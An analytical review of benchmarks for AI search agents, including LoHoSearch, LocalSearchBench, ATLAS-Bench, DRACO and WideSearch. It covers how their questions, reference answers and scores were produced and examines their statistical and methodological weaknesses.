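Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, each with a search tool, a page-reading tool and a 200,000-token context window. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 34.74%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 followed at about 16%, although refusals and service failures may have affected the DeepSeek and Kimi scores. The other seven scored between 2.3% and 13.3%. Each score is the average from two language-model judges with different grading instructions, because the team found that a single judge could be too strict or too lenient.

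MiniMax M2.5, which could answer many BrowseComp questions from memory, scored only 2.3%. This suggests that choosing unpopular entities does make memory less useful.

The models' stated confidence also differed widely from their accuracy, with a gap, called the calibration error, of 31 to 76 points. These figures are less exact because some models left out their confidence. All the models predate the GPT-6 series, so 34.74% reflects agents as of June 2026 and is probably no longer the best possible score.

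In a closer comparison of the two benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.84% on BrowseComp and 10.02% on LoHoSearch. Its correct runs took an average of 35 tool calls on BrowseComp (median 26) and 61 on LoHoSearch (median 59). The LoHoSearch figures cover only the tenth of the questions that the model got right, which are presumably among the easiest, so a typical question may well need more calls.

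The model scored 11.89% on tree-structured questions and 8.01% on graph-structured ones. Zhao and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction and attribute it to structural complexity, but with fewer than 300 questions of each kind, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

Long searches fill up the context window, so the team also tested two ways of freeing space once it is 80% full. With the summary method, the model condenses its history and restarts the search from that summary. With discard-all, it drops every earlier tool call and starts again from the question alone. The team combined each method with a verification step, which checks whether an answer meets all the conditions before the agent submits it.

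| Setup for DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 58.84% | 10.02% |
| Summary | 63.90% | 11.31% |
| Discard-all | 67.10% | 12.41% |
| Summary and verification | 67.81% | 15.35% |
| Discard-all and verification | 72.87% | 16.82% |

The best combination added 14.0 points on BrowseComp and 6.8 on LoHoSearch. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that current methods help much less on harder questions, but that depends on the measure. The LoHoSearch score rose by 68% of its starting value, compared with 24% for BrowseComp, but the combination recovered about a third of the BrowseComp questions that the model had been getting wrong and less than 8% of those on LoHoSearch.

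Most of the LoHoSearch gain also came from verification. Discard-all, which frees context space, added 2.4 points by itself, and verification added another 4.4. This is expected with so many near misses, since an agent that accepts a candidate after checking only some of the clues will often be wrong.

Repeated attempts helped more than either method. In 16 independent attempts per question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the right answer at least once for 38.3% of the questions, up from 9.3% with one attempt. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence gave a score of 24.6%, though this requires 16 full runs per question. The result suggests that the model's confidence is useful for ranking its answers even though the confidence values are poorly calibrated.

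### Are the questions hard or flawed?

A low score can mean that the questions are hard or that they are flawed. Annotators confirmed a unique answer for only 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, they searched thoroughly and found no other valid answer, but couldn't rule one out. If one exists, an agent that finds it gets no credit.

This can't explain most of the difficulty, however. Even if every question that GPT-5.5, the best agent in the test, got right was one whose answer annotators had confirmed as unique, it would have answered only about 49% of such questions correctly (34.74 / 70.8).

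The difficulty filter is another concern because it removed questions that a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent solved reliably. The remaining questions are hard for that agent but may not be as hard for other models. The same model also wrote the questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could favor some model families over others. The main results show no obvious penalty for DeepSeek's newer models, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second. But the comparison with BrowseComp relies on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is related to the filtering model, so it may exaggerate the gap between the benchmarks.

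The team's evidence that human authors choose easier entities has a similar weakness. The hidden entities next to the answer were much more popular in BrowseComp than in LoHoSearch, and even among equally popular entities, BrowseComp's search spaces were smaller. The team could read LoHoSearch's entities from the graph, but had to extract BrowseComp's from agents' successful runs or have DeepSeek-V3.2 reconstruct them from the question and answer. A model may well favor familiar names when it reconstructs a chain.

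There is also no guarantee that an agent can find the answers. The agent that checks whether an answer meets the conditions is given the answer, so it never has to find it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed all 16 attempts at 61.7% of the questions, and we can't tell from these failures alone which questions are very hard and which are defective.

### Requiring that an agent can succeed

A generator described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) does include such a requirement. It produces part of the search training data for K2-Horizon, a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

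It also follows Wikipedia links, but it joins them into chains, and each step tends to lead to a more widely linked page. For example, a chain might go from *Salt Hours* to Fenwick Studio and then to the city where the studio stands. Before using a link, the generator finds the passage that mentions the next entity and extracts the relation and a supporting quotation. If any link lacks this support, the generator discards the whole chain. This prevents it from treating a mention alone as evidence of a relation such as recording or producing.

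The question then follows the chain in reverse, from the well-known city to the hidden album. It identifies each entity only by its relation to the one before, so an agent has to find the studio before it can look for the album. If several albums were recorded at the studio, the generator adds details that together fit only the intended one. Each detail has to be common enough that it doesn't identify the album by itself.

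Finally, the generator replaces names with descriptions drawn from the entities' articles and rejects any rewrite that still contains a name. It can vary the number of hops and the number of disguised entities independently. The easiest questions have two hops and no disguised entities, and the hardest have six hops and four disguised entities.

Each question must then pass a test from both sides. A strong model without search has to fail all eight of its attempts, while an agent with search has to succeed at least once in eight. The agent's success rate over its first four attempts must also stay below a ceiling, which depends on the difficulty level. If the agent solves a question with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight is

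1 − (1 − s)⁸.

This is about 94% for s = 0.3 but only 34% for s = 0.05, so the test discards about two-thirds of the sound questions that the agent could solve one time in twenty. The loss is small for training data, because a model that learns from its own successes gets little from a question it almost never solves. But the test would remove many of the most useful questions from a benchmark meant to stay difficult for the best agents.

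*Iris* uses a weaker test, in which a reference model must fail to answer the question from memory but succeed when given the facts behind it. Passing this test shows that the answer follows from those facts, but not that anyone could find them by searching.

### Learning from an agent's shortcuts

Xu and colleagues built SAGE, a system for generating training questions, to narrow the gap between the searches a question writer plans and those an agent needs. One agent receives a random Wikipedia document and a target of three to seven searches, explores further documents, and writes a question with an answer. A second agent then tries to answer the question four times. The question passes if at least one attempt gives the intended answer and the shortest correct attempt uses at least the target number of searches.

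Only 18% of the first drafts passed, although the second agent could reproduce the answers to 71% of them. Most of the failed drafts were therefore too easy. Setting a target for the number of searches had hardly any effect by itself. Questions needed an average of 3.3 searches with a target and 3.2 without one.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind both agents, classified why the easy cases were easy. In 35% of them, facts that the writer had planned as separate hops were in the same document. In another 21%, one query returned several documents that were meant to require separate searches. Another 31% were so specific that they were easy to search for, and the remaining 13% only looked complex. The writer can't reliably predict the first two problems, because they depend on what the document collection contains and how the search engine ranks it.

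SAGE therefore gives the first agent the record of the second agent's searches and asks it to revise the question. In one example, the first question named a publisher and a book fair in Bangladesh and asked for the date of the book sale that started the fair. The question was meant to take four searches, but the second agent needed only two. The revised question, which took four searches, described the publisher only as someone who founded a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War, and the fair as a national book fair.

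After three rounds of feedback, 50% of the questions passed. Discarding failed questions and generating new ones reached 47% in as many rounds, so most of the improvement came from trying again. The feedback seems to matter more for questions with higher targets.

SAGE probably also rejects many sound questions because they are too hard for the second agent, which tests them. According to the analysis, 74% of the drafts whose answer that agent never reproduced failed because of its searching or reasoning, and 19% failed because of the question writer. The other 7% were ambiguous.

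Harder questions weren't always better for training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.1% on SAGE's test questions after training on data from two rounds of feedback, but 34.1% after training on the harder data from three rounds. Its score on FRAMES also fell, from 32.3% to 28.1%.

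## How LocalSearchBench turns user queries into multi-hop tasks

Another way to build multi-hop questions is to start with searches many people make, such as where to eat after a show, and make them harder. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) did this for what the Chinese industry calls local life services, which include restaurants, shops, hotels, clinics and tourist sites.

A team from several universities and Meituan, the company behind LoHoSearch, built LocalSearchBench. The team collected short queries, most of them from users of a large local-services platform, and had annotators expand them into 900 tasks of three to five hops, 100 for each of nine Chinese cities. Agents answer them by searching the web and a database of 1,354,185 merchants. An earlier version had 300 tasks in three cities.

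### The merchant records

To find merchants, the team searched around 10,741 landmarks, such as stations, schools and hospitals, using 927 search terms. It reports 9,956,907 searches in total, exactly the number needed to try every term at every landmark. The searches produced more than 1.6 million records from 2025. Dining businesses make up 35% of the records, lifestyle services 25% and shops 20%. The rest are hotels, healthcare and tourism.

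The raw records had 12 fields, many of them blank. A language model expanded each record to 29 fields, with instructions to keep whatever the platform had recorded and fill the gaps with reasonable values. For example, it could give a merchant without a review count any number up to 10,000, and it inferred map coordinates from the district. In a second pass, the model rewrote seven fields that could identify a business, such as its name, phone number and exact address, but kept the city and district.

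The team tested how these changes affected search. The added detail improved results by 16.5% on NDCG@10, a measure that is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Rewriting the identifying fields lowered results by no more than 0.4%. The team concludes that the finished records preserve realistic search signals. But fuller records are also easier to search, so agents probably do better with them than they would with the platform's own incomplete data.

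The quality of the added text is less certain. In the earlier version, a language model and four human evaluators graded a sample of records field by field. The evaluators agreed with the model on 86.51% of judgments overall. Agreement was 100% for the city and district, but only 71.61% for the products on sale and 62.51% for the description of the business.

Changing the names should also make parametric knowledge less helpful than it is for questions about Wikipedia, because a model can't remember a restaurant whose name the team made up. But a web search for that restaurant will find nothing useful, and may find a real business with a similar name.

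### From a short query to a multi-hop question

The team started with 1,200 single-hop queries. About 90% came from the platform, and the rest came from other sources to cover complex situations that are rare in the platform's logs. The project's website gives examples of single-hop queries, such as a search for hotpot restaurants near Wudaokou, a neighborhood in Beijing.

The team grades difficulty on a scale of five levels:

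| Level | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| 1, Basic | One precise thing, with at most two conditions |
| 2, Advanced | One thing described vaguely, or with three or more conditions |
| 3, Intelligent | Several things at once, requiring comparison, outside information or a sequence of steps |
| 4, Expert | A plan suited to a particular person, perhaps using information that is hard to get |
| 5, AGI | A task across several platforms, including carrying it out and recovering when something goes wrong |

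LocalSearchBench uses only levels 3 and 4. The lower levels don't need several steps of reasoning, and the team considers level 5 too hard to simulate offline because the agent would have to act on live platforms. The hotpot search is at level 1, so it needs more requirements to become a task.

Before adding them, the team prepared a profile of each city with its landmarks, cultural events, local dishes and typical prices. Annotators checked the profiles for accuracy. The team also replaced relative times with fixed dates, because the answer to a question like "What is open tonight?" changes with the date.

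Annotators from the platform then chose about 100 queries for each city, filled in local details, and added two to four requirements to each, which the paper calls reasoning segments. A segment may require the agent to compare merchants, plan a schedule, follow one event with another or reconcile conflicting constraints. Each question has one more hop than it has added segments, so the questions range from three to five hops.

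The hotpot search might be expanded into this question about an invented film night: "We are going to the Lantern Film Night in Wudaokou on Saturday, October 18, 2025. Which hotpot restaurant nearby will still be open when it ends, for no more than 120 yuan a person, and which hotel nearby will still let us check in?"

For each question, annotators recorded the number of hops, what each hop should find, and which tool it needs. The plan for the hotpot question would look like this, where LocalRAG is the benchmark's own tool for searching the merchant database:

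| Hop | What the agent has to find | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When the film night ends | Web search |
| 2 | A hotpot restaurant nearby that is open then and within the budget | LocalRAG |
| 3 | A hotel nearby that accepts guests at that hour | LocalRAG |

The plan records the hops that the annotator intended, but an agent may not need all of them. If it recommends a restaurant and a hotel that are open around the clock, it doesn't need to look up when the films end. MuSiQue's filters were designed to catch shortcuts of this sort, whereas a written plan doesn't show whether an agent can succeed without following it.

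### What users wrote and what annotators wrote

Annotators built the multi-hop tasks by adding hops to seed queries, about nine in ten of which came from real users. In the example, a user wanted hotpot near Wudaokou, and an annotator added the film night, the budget and the hotel. LocalSearchBench describes the finished tasks as coming from real user queries, but that is accurate only for those seed queries.

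The added hops are informed guesses about what a user might ask. The team studied how people search on the platform, and the annotators who work there presumably know which services people combine. But someone planning that evening might search for the film times, eat wherever was open and never put the three needs into one question.

Annotators also seem to have reused the same sentence patterns. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared 400 LocalSearchBench questions with 400 from *ATLAS-Bench*, a later test of local search from Alibaba's map service. They scored variety of wording from 0 to 1, where a low score means that most short runs of characters in a question also occur in other questions. LocalSearchBench scored 0.06 and ATLAS-Bench 0.46.

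The benchmarks differed much less in meaning. On a measure of how far apart the questions are in subject, LocalSearchBench scored 0.49 and ATLAS-Bench 0.58. When Zhang and colleagues split the LocalSearchBench questions into single hops and removed duplicates, its score rose to 0.60. The individual needs are therefore as varied as those in ATLAS-Bench, but the sentences that join them follow a few templates. Alibaba has an interest in the comparison because it competes with Meituan, but the measures are mechanical. Repeated wording matters most if someone trains an agent on part of the set, because the agent could learn the templates and do better on the remaining questions.

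### Reference answers

To produce a reference answer for each question, the team used LocalRAG to retrieve merchants for each step. Language models then drafted an answer from the results with help from specialists. In the earlier version, the models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their instructions were to cite details from the merchant records and add nothing else.

The team then checked the draft against the annotators' plan, hop by hop. For the hotpot question, this means checking that the first hop yields an end time, that the restaurant is open at that time, and that the hotel accepts guests then. Three experts, identified in the earlier version of the paper as three of its authors, also reviewed the answers independently, correcting facts and filling in omissions. Finally, the team dropped questions that were ambiguous, had incomplete answers or didn't make sense as something a customer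 would ask.

The reference answers depend on the same search tool that the agents use, a weakness that careful reviewing can't fully remove. If LocalRAG ranks the most suitable hotpot restaurant too low to appear in its results, the people and models writing the reference may never see it. An agent that phrases its query differently might find that restaurant, and the judge would then have to recognize it as a valid alternative.

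### Two tools and five rounds

The test environment, LocalPlayground, gives an agent two tools. One of them, LocalRAG, stores each merchant record as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When it receives a query, LocalRAG identifies the city, turns the query into a vector, and picks the 100 records from that city whose vectors are most similar to the query's. A second model compares each of the 100 with the query more closely, and LocalRAG returns the best 20. The team found that this two-stage search ranked merchants better than one stage alone.

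The other tool searches the web through Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and also returns 20 results. It is meant for facts that the merchant records lack, such as the weather, the news or when a film night ends.

An agent has at most five rounds and may call each tool once per round. On the hotpot question, it could search the web for the end time in the first round, then look for a restaurant in the second and a hotel in the third. It couldn't look for the restaurant and hotel in the same round because each needs its own call to LocalRAG.

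Writing the answer also seems to use up a round. In the earlier version, agents that had only LocalRAG averaged roughly one more round than tool calls. If so, the hotpot question leaves one round to spare, but a chain of five dependent hops exceeds the limit unless one search answers two of the hops. Either way, no run can make more than ten tool calls, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 61 in its correct runs on LoHoSearch.

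An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, then checks the result against the reference answer and a checklist of the question's constraints. For the hotpot question, the checklist would include the neighborhood, the type of food, the budget, the opening hours and the hotel's check-in time. The checklist lets the judge accept a restaurant other than the one in the reference answer.

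Correctness is all or nothing, so an agent that finds the right hotel but a restaurant that costs 140 yuan a person should get no credit. The judge also rates completeness, fluency, safety and faithfulness (not making things up) from 0 to 10, and the team converts the ratings to percentages. In the earlier version, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, graded each answer five times, and the team averaged the results to reduce noise.

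### How the models scored

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 35.60% of the tasks right. If every task had four hops that succeeded or failed independently, that score would mean the model got about 77% of single hops right. The models averaged 60.32% for completeness and 30.72% for faithfulness.

On the website, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 77.63% for completeness but, in an older result, 32.93% for correctness. Its typical wrong answer therefore addresses most of the question and looks like a finished plan, which makes the error harder for a user to notice.

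Agents also searched less than the questions seem to require. Every question has at least three planned hops, but the averages on the website range from 1.73 to 3.21 tool calls per question. GPT-4.1 made the fewest calls and had the lowest correctness, at 18.56%. But more calls didn't guarantee a better score. Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on averaged 2.80 calls and got 25.63% right, while the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged 2.31 and got 30.24%.

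LocalSearchBench reports that thinking models, which work through intermediate steps before they act or answer, do much better than other models, with average correctness of 30.49% compared with 21.30%. But the eight non-thinking results in the paper's table average 23.95%, which reduces the gap from about nine points to six and a half.

Even the smaller gap exaggerates what thinking adds, because the two groups contain different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is in one and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other. A better comparison uses models that the team ran in both modes. The website lists five:

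| Model | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.21% | 25.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.76% | 25.63% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.18% | 30.24% |
| GLM-4.6 | 28.97% | 32.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.81% | 32.93% |

The gains average about four points, ranging from nine for the largest Qwen model to almost zero for DeepSeek-V3.2. Using the published paper's higher score for DeepSeek-V3.2 would raise the average somewhat. Thinking probably helps, but it leaves most questions unsolved.

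### Web search and extra rounds

Giving agents web search as well as LocalRAG raised correctness by 8.92 points and lowered faithfulness by 2.83. In the earlier version, all ten models gained correctness, by an average of 4.37 points, and nine lost faithfulness, two of them by at most a tenth of a point.

The gain from web search is unsurprising because annotators had assigned some of the hops to it. An agent without it has to guess when the film night ends. He et al. attribute the loss of faithfulness to noise in the web results. The invented merchant names may make this worse, because if an agent looks up its chosen restaurant's opening hours, anything it finds will be about another business.

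Correctness was highest with a limit of five rounds. The earlier version gives the full curve for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model at the time:

| Maximum rounds | Tool calls per question | Correct | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 30.87% | 64.78% |
| 3 | 2.58 | 31.12% | 63.50% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 32.11% | 64.26% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 34.34% | 60.80% |
| 6 | 3.79 | 32.77% | 60.56% |
| 7 | 3.81 | 31.65% | 61.32% |
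| 8 | 3.68 | 31.32% | 61.33% |

He and colleagues think that rounds beyond the fifth bring in distracting information. This is plausible, but the test had only 300 questions, so the drop from five rounds to six amounts to about five questions. The data fit performance levelling off after five rounds almost as well as they fit it falling.

The first row of the table shows that, with a limit of two rounds, the model made fewer than two tool calls per question, yet it reached nine-tenths of its best score on questions with at least three planned hops. Perhaps one call often covers several hops, since it returns 20 merchants with full details. The judge may also have passed answers that skipped a step. Many of the questions the model got right evidently didn't require the chain of searches the annotators planned.

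### Why 580 runs failed

The team also sorted 580 failed trajectories from one model by their main cause. That count matches DeepSeek-V3.2, which got 35.60% of the 900 tasks correct. They illustrate the failures with a chain whose second and third hops both depend on the first. The hotpot question has the same structure, so it can be used to show how each kind of failure might arise.

Unstable tool use, in which the agent can use both of its tools but doesn't do so reliably, accounts for 38.6% of the failures. For example, the agent might ask LocalRAG when the film night ends. The merchant database doesn't hold that information, but the tool always returns its 20 closest matches, which might include a cinema that closes at ten. The agent may then take ten as the end time and find a restaurant and a hotel to suit it. In another run, it may use the web correctly for the first hop and search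 for a restaurant, but then name a hotel without searching for one.

In 30.9% of cases, the agent had no explicit plan for the hops. It might start with the restaurant, because hotpot is the most concrete part of the question, and choose one that closes at 10:30. If it then finds that the films end at 11, it has to repeat the second hop after already using two of its five rounds. An agent that listed the hops first would have found that the restaurant and the hotel both depend on when the films end.

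Noise in a long context caused 18.8% of the failures. By the end of the third hop, the agent may have 20 web results and 40 merchant records in its history, each record with 29 fields. Even if the search has found the correct restaurant, the agent may match one restaurant's name with another's closing time.

The remaining 11.7% involve queries that leave out constraints. An agent that searches for "hotpot Wudaokou" has dropped both the budget and the time. LocalRAG ranks records by how well they match the query, so it won't favor restaurants that are cheap or open late, and all 20 results may be unsuitable. Including the budget should help, but perhaps less than one would expect, because ranking by similarity in meaning doesn't reliably exclude restaurants that are too expensive.

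The first two causes account for 403 of the 580 failures, and in these the agent erred more in deciding what to do than in reading what it had found. The website's ratings of whole trajectories are consistent with this. The judge rated 75.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's actions as relevant but gave it only 48.9% for gathering enough evidence, so the agent mostly searched for sensible things but stopped too early.

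The exact shares are less reliable because each failure has only one label, though the causes overlap. An agent without a plan is more likely to skip a tool call or forget the budget, and an annotator has to decide which mistake came first. The shares also cover only one model, and GPT-4.1, which made about half as many tool calls, could well have a different mix of failures.

### What the scores depend on

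Claude models helped draft the reference answers and judge the results. None of the tested agents ran on Claude, so the judge wasn't grading its own answers. But the drafting and judging models may share blind spots. If the drafting model misread a merchant's opening hours and the reviewers missed it, a Claude judge would be less likely than an unrelated model to detect the mistake.

The scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. GPT-4.1's faithfulness score fell from 72.63% in the earlier version to 28.85% on the current leaderboard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 78.26% to 35.02%. Harder questions or stricter grading are more likely explanations than such a large decline in the models' honesty, so a faithfulness score of 30% doesn't mean that 70% of an answer is invented.

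Correctness also changed between versions, falling from 26.76% to 18.56% for GPT-4.1 and rising from 26.09% to 32.41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between the two models grew from under 1 point to about 14. These shifts are too large to be due to chance alone, and they suggest that the ranking of models depends on the choice of questions and grading rules. The broad result held up better, with a best score of 34.34% in the first version and 35.60% in the second.

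Fixed dates only partly solve the problem of changing facts, because Baidu's results still change even though the merchant database doesn't. The page that listed the film night's end time in October 2025 may be gone a year later, and an agent tested then would fail however well it searched. Comparing new models fairly with old ones would therefore require saving copies of the web results or rerunning the old models.

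All the tested models date from 2025, and as of April 2026 the project's leaderboard had no newer models than the paper's. The best score, 35.60%, is therefore weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would do on the same questions.

### Newer models on a similar test

ATLAS-Bench, from October 2026, is the closest available guide. Its 1,200 queries cover three districts: Chaoyang in Beijing, Huangpu in Shanghai, and the thinly populated Dabancheng in Urumqi. Each began as a logged search by a user of Alibaba's map service. A language model then added requirements based on the details and reviews of a place the user had opened in the service or traveled to. In LocalSearchBench, too, users supplied the starting queries and someone else made them harder.

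The queries distinguish demands from preferences. For instance, a user may require a quiet restaurant and prefer one that costs around 60 yuan. An agent's recommendation is acceptable if evidence shows that the place meets every demand and the agent says which preferences, if any, the place doesn't meet. The recommendation doesn't have to match the original user's choice. Agents search a fixed database of places and reviews, without the web, and again have five rounds.

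GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, giving at least one acceptable recommendation for 85.3% of the queries that had an answer. GPT-6-Luna did so for only 67.3%, partly because it often recommended nothing. But its answers passed the factual accuracy checks 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GLM-5.3.

These results are much higher than those on LocalSearchBench, only partly because the models are newer. An agent in ATLAS-Bench can list up to ten places and succeed if one is acceptable. It also looks for one kind of place that meets several conditions, so it rarely has to finish one search before starting the next. Even Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with thinking turned off, succeeded on 54.0% of the queries.

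Tool-use errors were the largest cause of failure among weaker models here, at 35.3%, close to their share in LocalSearchBench. Across all models, the largest cause was misunderstanding the request.

One experiment in ATLAS-Bench is closer to a LocalSearchBench task. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-Max to plan a couple's day out in Chaoyang, first as one request and then as seven, one for each stage of the day. Splitting the request gave the model an explicit plan, which nearly a third of failed LocalSearchBench runs had lacked. The resulting itinerary was more detailed and, in the team's view, more useful. However, it met 57.8% of the constraints, down from 77.8%, and failed the factual check because the evidence didn't support some of its claims. This was a single case, but it suggests that a plan is of limited use when the agent can't complete each step reliably.

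## Broad research tasks modelled on users' requests

A LocalSearchBench question takes three to five hops. People also give search agents tasks that take hundreds of lookups, such as listing every concert on a singer's tours or comparing the leaders of every political party in Europe.

Four benchmarks cover broad research tasks modelled on users' requests. DRACO tasks require a written report, WideSearch tasks require a filled-in table, and WANDR tasks require a large collection of items with evidence for each. MoNaCo questions usually have short answers, such as a name or a percentage, that depend on dozens of facts.

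### What users contributed

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, built DRACO from its own logs. According to *DRACO* (2026), the company randomly sampled 1,000 difficult English requests that users had sent to its research agent in September and October 2025. It counted a request as difficult if the user had given the agent's previous answer a thumbs-down or later expressed dissatisfaction.

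A language model rewrote each request to remove personal information and ambiguity, and no human analyst saw the originals. Further rewriting added context, such as the user's job, the form of the report and the sources to consult, and widened the scope, for instance by adding years, companies or countries. Another model then filtered out requests that were too easy, had no clear limits or had answers that experts had no shared standard for judging. Perplexity drew 100 tasks from the rest, matching the mix of subjects its users ask about, and in-house experts reviewed them.

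One request about factory robots changed as follows. The "before" version had already gone through the privacy step.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Industrial automation | Industrial automation for manufacturing in Saudi Arabia, 2015–2025 |
| Robots | Adoption rates | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or a similar measure |
| Government | How its initiatives drive demand | How Saudi Vision 2030 has driven demand, citing specific measures in official documents |
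| Companies | Projects won by major players | Named contracts that Siemens and ABB have won in two Saudi megaprojects since 2021, with values and links |
| Sales | Implications for a sales rep | Three practical implications for a rep selling to Saudi manufacturers |
| Sources | None given | A list of preferred sources, and an appendix with a citation for every claim |

The user may have mentioned Saudi Arabia before the privacy step removed it, or a model may have supplied it. Some details look invented. Another user wanted investment advice "based on my situation", and the finished task describes a 42-year-old freelance graphic designer in Toronto who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars and has children aged 8 and 11. Graders need some details like these, but the details also determine most of what the agent has to look up. A model therefore supplies many of the hops in DRACO tasks, although the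 subjects come from users.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also began with real queries, but human annotators at the Chinese company ByteDance picked those that could become large table-filling tasks and rewrote them to be precise. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 1, 2010 and May 1, 2025, in date order, with columns for the date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

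Wong and colleagues dropped any task that a language model could complete from memory, or that took an annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. The final set has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, on 18 topics. Every answer has to stay the same over time, which makes grading fair but excludes a lot of what people want to know. For example, they motivate the benchmark partly with a job seeker who needs every vacancy that fits certain criteria, but this rule excludes such a task because vacancies change.

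For *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) paid 24 crowdworkers to write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Each worker saw five examples of time-consuming questions. The resulting questions include one about the three most common professions among the fathers of men who won the Oscar for best actor. The researchers used no logged queries because, they observe, people seldom type such demanding questions into search engines, and most conversations with AI systems are private.

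The crowdworkers wrote 1,851 questions for MoNaCo, and 1,315 passed the later checks. The questions imitate real users' requests fairly convincingly. In a blind test, graduate students thought 20% of a MoNaCo sample was machine-written, compared with 7% of a sample from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

WANDR's 500 tasks are synthetic too. Perplexity generated them from search traces (records of earlier searches), so a task may resemble users' work without being any one person's request.

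### Scoring a report with a rubric

Perplexity recruited 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, to write a rubric for grading the reports on each task. Each rubric is a list of weighted criteria. DRACO's rubrics average 39 criteria, about half of which are facts that the report must state correctly. The others concern depth of analysis, presentation and citations. About one criterion in ten describes a fault and has a negative weight.

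An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 when the criterion is met and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ mᵢwᵢ / Σ max(0, wᵢ),

with results below 0 raised to 0, and the whole expressed as a percentage. The denominator is the total for a report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults.

A small invented rubric for the Saudi request might look like this:

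| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the market | +10 | Met |
| Names a contract won by ABB | +10 | Met |
| Names a contract won by Siemens | +10 | Unmet |
| Cites an official Vision 2030 document | +5 | Met |
| Gives a contract value with no source | −10 | Met |

The report earns 10 + 10 + 5 − 10 = 15 points out of a possible 35, or 43%. Without the unsourced value it would have scored 71%. *DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, the share of criteria on which the report did the right thing. Here that is three out of five, or 60%.

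Medical rubrics have much harsher penalties, as low as −500 for a dangerous recommendation, which would reduce almost any report to zero.

A second specialist reviewed each rubric, and then Perplexity's own agent attempted the task. If the agent scored above 90%, the rubric went back to its author for revision. This happened to about 45% of the tasks.

### Perplexity's lead on its own benchmark

Perplexity tested its agent with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus as the underlying model. It also tested research agents from Google and OpenAI, and the two Claude models with search and code tools but without Perplexity's harness. Gemini-3-Pro was the main judge, and Perplexity repeated the grading with two other judges.

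| System | Gemini-3-Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with tools | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Google's research agent | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's research agent (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with tools | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI's research agent (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

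Perplexity has a conflict of interest in DRACO because it supplied the tasks, commissioned the rubrics and ran the test that its own product won. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* credits DRACO to a Perplexity team and Jeremy Yang, a professor at the school.

Perplexity's main defense is that the ranking was stable whichever model did the judging. That's true of the top four places, but lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as the judge and lost to it by 9.3 with Sonnet. The lead of Perplexity's best system over Claude Opus 4.6 also varied, from 10.7 points with Gemini to 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Sonnet. Perplexity says it picked Gemini as the main judge based on an internal study of how well models agree with people.

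Changing the judge can't remove a bias in the tasks or rubrics, because all three judges used the same ones. Perplexity sampled requests from dissatisfied users of its own service and toughened rubrics on which its own agent did well, which may have worked against it in some respects. But it chose what context to add after finding that its agent succeeded more often on requests with plenty of context and a well-defined scope, so the rewriting moved requests toward a form that suits its product. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and only tests on tasks that Perplexity didn't prepare could show how far its lead extends.

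The comparison with Claude also shows the effect of Perplexity's harness, because the same models appear with and without it. The harness added 20.5 points to Opus 4.5 but only 10.7 to Opus 4.6, so the newer model seems to need it less. Perplexity compared against the plain models because Anthropic didn't offer its research product to developers.

All the systems scored higher for presentation than for factual accuracy. Perplexity's best system earned 90.3% of the available points for presentation, 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citations. A reader who judges a report by how professional it looks will overrate it, much as with the polished but wrong plans in LocalSearchBench.

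### Why almost no table is perfect

Wong and colleagues score the agent's table in three ways. The strictest is the success rate, the share of tasks on which the table matches the reference in every row and cell. The other two are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the agent's entries that are right) with recall (the share of the reference entries the agent found). Row F1 counts a row as right only if every cell in it is right, and cell F1 counts each cell separately.

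The best results from August 2025 show how far apart these measures are:

| System | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own web mode | 4.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
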